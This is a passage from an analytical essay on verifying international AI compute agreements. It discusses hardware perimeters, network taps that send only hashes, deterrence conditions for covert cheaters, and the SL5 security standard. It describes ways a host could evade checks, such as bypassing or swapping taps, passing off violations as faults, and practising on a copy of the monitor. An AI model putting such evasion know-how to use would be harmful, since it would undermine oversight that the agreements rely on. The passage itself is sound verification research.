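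The burden would also be uneven. In the data that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, China has only about 1.1 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips, so a rule covering every large hall would probably put far more foreign monitors in the United States than in China. An equal number of portals on each side might be easier to negotiate, but would cover a smaller share of American chips. Russia, which no longer had inspectors in Utah, refused to let monitoring at Votkinsk continue after 2009. This suggests that such an imbalance can eventually end an arrangement.

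Espionage is a weaker objection to a portal than to the checks on use that the portal is meant to support. A government might let foreign inspectors count boards at the dock but refuse to let them learn what the boards are used for.

### The perimeter as one layer of a larger system

Newer designs are meant to address that refusal by checking the work itself without showing it to the inspecting side. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes devices called network taps that copy the data passing in and out of groups of AI servers. The taps send the inspecting side only hashes, which are short codes calculated from the data. A hash doesn't reveal the data, but it would no longer match if the host later changed the data.

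The inspecting side can later pick some hashes at random and ask the host for the original data. The host feeds the data into a sealed set of computers inside its facility, where machines trusted by each side separately repeat the calculation and compare results. If the results match and the work was allowed, the inspecting side learns little more than that.

All of this fails if someone can run a cable around a tap or secretly replace the tap. Cankaya therefore makes physical security a prerequisite. Monitors would continuously watch the outer perimeter, everyone who enters or leaves, the devices those people touch, and the cables to the taps. Sensors would listen for suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers. Inspectors would use random samples to check other things, including the seals, the sensors themselves, and whether devices came from their supposed makers.

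So the guards at the entrance have to count accelerators and also look for storage drives and small transmitters, either of which would be easier to hide than a two-GPU board. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) treats the data center as the outermost of several perimeters and suggests multinational guards and unannounced inspections. Cankaya adds that the host may want inspection teams of people from different backgrounds who watch each other, in case one of them is a spy.

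Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. MIRI estimates that the parts for its defenses against hidden communication would cost less than 1%, not counting guards. If resident monitors cost $11 million a year, as assumed earlier, they would add about 0.7% of the hardware's value annually at the example hall, or 3.3% over five years. The five-year total meets the 10% target but not the 1% target, which helps explain why Cankaya wants to automate as much as possible. Cankaya also wants equipment that operators can install within weeks or months, whereas CargoScan took 22 months to come into regular use.

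### Deterring a cheater who has to stay hidden

Cankaya argues that these checks don't have to be perfect, because a single discovery can expose a government that is secretly violating an agreement. A burglar, by contrast, can try again after setting off an alarm, so the defender has to stop every attempt. Cankaya borrows this idea from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who studied "covert adversaries", opponents who cheat only if they are unlikely to get caught.

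If P is the chance of getting caught, L the penalty and G the gain from cheating, Cankaya's condition for deterrence is

P × L > G.

Parshall uses a slightly different condition, P × L > (1 − P) × G, which assumes that a cheater who gets caught also loses the gain. Suppose the host steals two trays separately and the monitors have a 20% chance of catching each theft, so that P is 36%. The penalty then has to be at least 1.8 times the gain under Parshall's condition and at least 2.8 times under Cankaya's.

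Parshall's version fits a theft that monitors discover before the host can use the chips. Cankaya's is better for a secret training run that has already produced a model, since the host can keep a copy. Daley likewise argues that if the regime detects a run only after someone has copied the model, it provides information but no warning.

Imperfect checks are more effective against repeated cheating than against a single theft. If each daily check had a 5% chance of exposing a forbidden training run, and the checks were independent, a 30-day run would have a 79% chance of being caught. Random sampling also becomes more effective with repetition. Cankaya calculates that if 1% of records are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

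The argument depends on the cheater having something to lose. If a government believed that a secret model would give it a lasting military advantage worth 20 times the penalty, even Parshall's condition would require a detection rate above 95%. The cheater could also improve its odds by building a copy of the monitoring system and practicing on it, as Cankaya acknowledges, which is another reason to use several kinds of checks.

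### Alarms with more than one explanation

When a check fails, monitors can't tell the cause from the failure alone. A hash might not match because the host changed the data, a stray particle flipped a bit in memory, or the software misjudged an unusual case. Cankaya worries that a cheater could pass off real violations as malfunctions. If monitors detected 95% of violations but the host could explain away half of those, the chance of punishment would be below 48%. Treating every fault as cheating would be no better, because false accusations could quickly destroy the agreement. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction as a warning.

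The working paper recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which faults are common, then agreeing on increasingly intrusive steps that end with a finding of error or malice. It leaves the investigation itself for later, partly because the question is political.

A hardware account has an advantage here, because people can look for a missing tray. If they don't find it, they still have to decide whether the cause was theft or a clerical error. The agreement could set how many unexplained losses trigger a full recount and an inspection of the host's other sites. At the example hall, one tray would be a sensible threshold, since two stolen trays would exceed the draft treaty's limits.

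### A security standard that serves the owner

Some AI companies may build similar perimeters for their own reasons. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft dated March 2026 and released as a preprint in May, describes how to protect a company's most valuable models from the world's most capable spies. Its defenses are meant to stop attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion to spend on one operation. Thiergart also co-wrote the 2024 report on verifying AI agreements.

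The most sensitive equipment would be in "Red Zones", rooms with continuous walls, floors and ceilings, intrusion sensors, and no wireless devices. Every entrance and exit would have a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that stops one person from following another through. At least two authorized people would have to be present at all times. Anyone without the highest clearance would need a constant escort, and the company would log everything they did.

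Much of this would suit foreign monitors. The walls leave few ways to bypass the entrance, and a mantrap makes people easier to search as they pass through. The rules for visitors also resemble the treatment of inspectors at Votkinsk.

But the company's own security chief approves the site, and its own staff control the doors and keep the logs. That makes sense when the threat is a thief. If the company or its government wants to remove accelerators secretly, the staff can let them out and edit the logs. Thiergart and colleagues don't try to address this, because their standard is not meant to prove anything to a rival.

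An inspecting side could build on an SL5 site's security by adding its own cameras and seals, keeping a separate copy of the entry records, and searching departing people and cargo for accelerators. The owner would have to allow a foreign government's equipment inside an area designed to exclude foreign governments. The owner would probably accept the equipment more readily if it were just outside the Red Zone, where it could monitor the doors but not the servers.
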